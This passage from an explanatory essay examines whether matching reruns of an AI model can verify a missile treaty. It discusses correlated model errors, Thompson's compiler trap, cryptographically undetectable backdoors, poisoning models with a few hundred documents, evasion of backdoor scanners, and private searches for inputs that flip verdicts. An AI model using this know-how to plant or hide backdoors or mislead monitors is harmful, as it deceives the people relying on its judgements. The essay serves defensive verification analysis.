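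Companies may also refuse to share what a replay requires. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which checks selected parts of a model's later training, requires the auditor to have the checkpoints and data for those parts. Keeping them hidden from the auditor would require cryptographic proofs, which are harder to produce for training than for inference. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system from 2024 that took 22 minutes to prove a single training step of an image model with ten million weights. Until such proofs become much faster, two states that want to know how their shared model was made should choose a model whose full data and training code are available to both of them.

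## What does a matching rerun say about the model itself?

Suppose State A and State B reveal identical outputs with the finding that State B broke the limit in August. State B's own machines produced that text, so State B cannot accuse State A of inventing it. But State B can still object that the finding is false, because the match does not show that the finding is true.

The table lists what a match establishes, assuming that the states did not collude and that their machines did not share a fault.

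| Claim | Does a match establish it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Both outputs are what the agreed model gives on the agreed reports | Yes | |
| Neither state misreported the output | Yes | |
| The reports are genuine and complete | No | Sensors with different owners, and hashes of reports as they arrive |
| The question was fair | No | Asking it both ways |
| The answer is true | No | A different model, and tests on cases with known answers |
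| The model contains no backdoor | No | A replay of its training, and searches for triggers |
| Nobody tailored the evidence to the model | No | Random choices made after the evidence is fixed |

### False or selected evidence

Evidence can mislead even if every report in it is genuine. Suppose State B has exactly 300 missiles and moves one from silo 12 to silo 80 in August. One report records the missile leaving and another records it arriving. If somebody leaves out the first report, the rest point to 301 missiles, so both runs match in wrongly finding a breach.

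The states can detect missing reports and later changes by numbering reports as the sensors produce them and exchanging a hash of each day's reports. They also need a rule for which reports count, such as every report from certain stations between two dates.

A hash cannot show that a report was true when the sensor made it. State B could have covered a full silo to make it look empty, or State A could have fed its own sensor a false signal. Several sensors with different owners are harder to fool. It also helps if both states can examine all the raw data, as members of the nuclear test ban treaty can.

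### The wording of the question

The states may also have asked a question that favours one of them. Suppose the reports make a breach 70% likely and the model estimates this correctly. If the prompt sets the threshold for "breach" at more likely than not, both runs find a breach. If it sets the threshold at 90%, both runs clear State B. The outputs match in either case, but the finding depends on the threshold, and therefore on who chose it.

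Even careful wording can be ambiguous. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding tools a detailed specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The specification was unclear about whether to measure certain angles from the inside or the outside. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification required comparisons with limited precision, so programs that measured the angles differently gave different results in borderline cases.

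Language models can also lean towards answering "yes". In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave 15 models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". When two models both accepted a false claim, they had also both accepted its true opposite in 71% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. A model with this tendency might answer "yes" both when asked whether State B broke the limit and when asked whether State B kept to it.

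The states should therefore ask both questions about the same reports. If the model answers "yes" to both, one answer must be wrong, and the states can discard the finding without agreeing on which one. This check misses answers that are wrong but consistent. When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the tendency to answer "yes", contradictions revealed only 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared.

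### Why a thousand matches add no evidence

Suppose tests on past cases show that the model is right 90% of the time. The states then have reason to be 90% confident in its answer, and a thousand exact reruns should not change that, because an honest rerun gives the same text whether the answer is right or wrong.

A different model can add evidence, but how much depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model wrongly finds a breach in 10% of the cases where the accused state complied. According to a standard formula that Gorbett and colleagues use, the share of those cases in which both models are wrong is

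0.1 × 0.1 + r × 0.1 × 0.9

Here r is the correlation between the models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together.

| Correlation between errors | Share of cases in which both wrongly find a breach |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% |
| 1 (two copies of one model) | 10% |

In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the correlation between two models' answers averaged about 0.25. At that level, a second model would remove about two-thirds of the false findings, compared with nine-tenths if the two models' errors were unrelated.

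### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Engineers once hoped that the teams' errors would be unrelated. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities. The students wrote the interceptor program that Ron and colleagues later gave to coding tools, and were told not to discuss it with each other.

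The programs were very reliable individually. In a million random tests, six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 of the tests, two or more programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that unrelated errors would have produced about 127 such cases. In two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared failures came from the same oversight. For example, the program had to determine whether three radar points lay on a straight line, and more than one student forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Because of this, one program failed 231 tests and another failed 37, all of which the first program also failed.

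Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The 2026 repetition supports their main finding. Ron and colleagues tested 48 programs that AI had written in three programming languages and that had passed an entry test. They counted 429 joint failures in a million tests, compared with the 115 expected from unrelated errors. Many of the programs contained the same geometry mistake.

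Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Shared errors make a second opinion less useful, but it can still catch some mistakes.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models share errors partly because their makers use similar methods and much of the same text from the web. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. So although better models are likely to be wrong less often, their agreement may be a weaker sign that they are right.

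Other studies have found the same problem in tasks that require judgement:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

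*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven makers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones by the standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

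*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model tested failed on the same 5.2% of the problems in one mathematics test. But for each of 130 graduate science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. A vote may still pick the wrong answer when some models are right, but people can at least see from the disagreement that something is wrong.

The two states may need only a warning. Knight and Leveson describe how Swedish State Railways controlled signals around Gothenburg with two programs and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. The states could likewise add a second model. Each state would rerun both models at home, and they would send inspectors to the silos if the models gave different answers.

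Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce how often both accepted the same false claim. Using classifiers that read the models' internal numbers, they found that this happened for 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The states should therefore measure how often two candidate models fail together on cases with known answers, and not assume that choosing one from each state's companies will prevent shared mistakes.

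### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

The errors discussed so far have been accidental, but whoever made the model may have planted one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described this problem for ordinary software. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into instructions that a computer can run. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled a login program. The altered compiler also copied the alteration into any new version of itself that it compiled.

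The programmer could then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the altered one would contain the trap. Two rivals who used such a compiler to build the same login program would get files that matched bit for bit, and both files would accept the secret password. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

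David A. Wheeler later developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, which also compares files bit for bit but brings in a second compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The result is a new compiler that should do the same job as the suspect one, though its instructions may differ.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with what the suspect compiler produces from that source code.

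If the files match, the suspect compiler does what its source code describes, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trap. People still have to read the source code to check it for malicious code.

For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is to replay the training with independently written software. But while a few experts can read a compiler's source code, nobody can read all the documents used to train even a small language model.

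### Backdoors that no inspector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that in some cases an inspector cannot find a backdoor even with full access to the model. In its example, a bank orders a model to screen loan applications. The maker keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few digits.

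The first applies to any model, if secure digital signatures exist. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. State A and State B both hold the weights, and this result does not rule out finding the backdoor by inspecting them.

The second result holds even if the inspector has the weights and the training data. The maker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the altered model from an honest one would then require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. But the proof covers only two simple types of model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof relies on a single layer of random weights drawn from a known distribution, so it does not directly apply to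 models with many trained layers. Another construction covers language models, but it depends on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the second result to some networks with many layers. In its construction, the honest and altered models are so similar statistically that no test could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The maker can change any input a great deal while keeping the output almost the same. If this worked on the missile model, reports of 350 missiles could produce nearly the same output as reports of 300. But the proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, which ordinary language models do not have.

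If the states train a model themselves, they can block the methods that rely on tampered random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using a coin-flipping protocol, like the one the two states could use for their seed, and checking that the training followed the agreed method. They warn that this doesn't solve the problem if the maker also supplies the expertise, because the maker could choose a training method that suits its own purposes.

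### A few hundred poisoned documents

A much simpler way to plant a backdoor is to slip documents into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training data in which a certain phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase and otherwise behaved normally. The attack failed with 100 documents.

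Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it. Anyone who can publish a few hundred web pages might therefore be able to plant a backdoor, including a third country that wants State A and State B to quarrel.

A backdoor that produces a false treaty finding would be harder to plant than one that produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues also taught models to switch from English to German and to comply with harmful requests, but none of their tests involved a biased judgement about ambiguous evidence. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

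*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers some reassurance about this type of attack. The attacker labels examples as triggers or ordinary inputs, and the training process learns the rule that separates them. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same process. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant this way. The proof does not cover attackers who set the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers.

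The defender also has to get the examples, which the weights alone do not provide. If State A used a backdoor for only one false finding, State B would have one example to learn from, and each further use would give it another example.

### How well detection works in 2026

The states could search the model for backdoors before they accept it. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. One looks for unusual statistics in the weights and works best on small models. The other, which was more successful but takes far more computation, works backwards from the model's behaviour to find the trigger that activates the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods infeasible for large language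 models because these models accept so many possible inputs. Even when people find a backdoor, nobody knows how to remove it completely without damaging the model.

Newer tools for finding backdoors do well on small models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner tested on models with up to 14 billion weights found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), Khilar recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But an attacker who knows Khilar's method can train a model to evade it.

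Subtle triggers are harder to find. Microsoft's scanner depends on the model reproducing some of its poisoned training text when it generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. A clean scan would therefore give State B some reassurance about crude backdoors, but little about one that a rival state's best engineers had designed to escape detection.

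It may be possible to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y - u, and then has it add the two results. u cancels out, and the program never receives the pair that the attacker prepared for. The user repeats this several times with different random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right. The method extends to some simple prediction tasks, but nobody has found a similar way to disguise several thousand sensor reports and recover the right verdict.

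### Trying inputs in private

Even a model with no planted backdoor has weaknesses that a state can search for privately. Suppose State B wants to hide extra missiles. It can devise different disguises for a silo, write the sensor report it expects each one to produce, and run the model on those reports. If one disguise in 1,000 would change the verdict, State B has a 99.3% chance of finding one in 5,000 runs. It then uses that disguise on the real silos. The sensor reports are genuine and both runs match, but the verdict is wrong.

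State A could do something similar if its analysts write some of the reports. They could try both "heavy vehicle near silo 80" and "missile transporter near silo 80", and keep whichever wording produces a breach.

Such weaknesses often come from shortcuts that a model learned in training. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. They note that an attacker may be able to exploit a natural trojan just like a planted one.

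The states can make private testing less useful by leaving some of the inputs to chance. For example, a random number published after State B has finished its preparations could determine which silos the satellites photograph and at what hour. This works well against a trick that depends on one angle or time of day, but does little against a disguise that State B can put on every silo. A fixed form for the reports, with boxes for the type of vehicle and its distance from the silo, would leave State A's analysts less room to choose their words or include a trigger phrase.

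They could also list several models and draw one at random after finalizing the evidence. State B would then need a disguise that worked on most of the models. Shared errors weaken this protection, because an input that misleads one model may well mislead the others.

The states could also keep the model sealed until the evidence is fixed. A third party could train it, publish a hash of the weights, and encrypt the file with a key split between the two states. Neither state could run the model until both released their parts of the key. But neither could test it for bias or backdoors before accepting it, and both would have to trust the third party not to leak a copy. Both states would have the model after the first verdict, so they would need a new one for the next year.

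The states could avoid the third party by agreeing on the training data and method in advance, then generating the seed only after they had fixed the evidence. Each would then train the model on its own machines and compare hashes. Nobody could have tested that exact model before the evidence was fixed, because it did not exist yet. However, either state could have trained similar models with other seeds, and an input that misled most of those would probably mislead the new one. This approach would also work only for small models, because exactly reproducible training is expensive.

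Private testing is therefore hard to prevent, and State A's best defence may be to run the same search. If State A finds a disguise that fools the model, it can ask for other sensors or a different model before State B exploits the weakness.

### Replaying and varying past verdicts

People who want to challenge a verdict can use the same access to the model. If they have its files and a complete run specification, they can rerun the case without one report and see what the model would have decided. This test is impossible with a panel of human experts, because its members cannot return to the knowledge and mood they had when they first decided the case.

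State B could remove one report at a time and rerun the model, which takes 4,000 runs for 4,000 reports. If the finding of "breach" disappears only when a certain report from State A is missing, the states know which report to investigate. They might find a forgery, an ambiguous phrase or a trigger. This test misses cases in which several reports each support the same false finding, because removing any one of them changes nothing.

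The states could also swap their names throughout the reports. If the model finds a breach when the evidence is about State B but not when the same evidence is about State A, it has treated the two states differently. State B could publish the altered file, and any other government with the model could run it and get exactly the same output, so State A could not dismiss the failure as an invention or a computer error.

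A published failure does not prove the original verdict wrong. Someone who tries enough changes to the evidence can probably find a harmless-looking one that reverses a correct answer, particularly if the model was almost evenly split. The other state should therefore be free to publish its own variations. If the verdict stays the same under nearly all reasonable rewordings, one exception is weak evidence against it.

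The states should also keep the model, the evidence and the run specification for every verdict. If researchers find a backdoor in the model ten years later, the states can search the old evidence for the trigger, remove it, and rerun each case to see which findings change.
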